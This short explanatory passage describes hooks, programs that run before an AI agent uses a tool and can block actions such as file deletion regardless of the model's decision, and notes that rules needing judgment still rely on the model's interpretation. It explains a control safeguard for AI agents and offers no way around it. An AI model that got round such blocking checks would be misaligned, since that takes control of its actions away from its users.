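For rules that must always hold, Anthropic recommends a hook, a program that runs before the agent uses a tool and can block the action whatever the model decides, like the separate filter for the kitchen robot. A hook can stop the agent from deleting a file because a program can recognize the command, but it can't enforce "explain the important tradeoffs". For a rule like that, the user still depends on how the model interprets the sentence.
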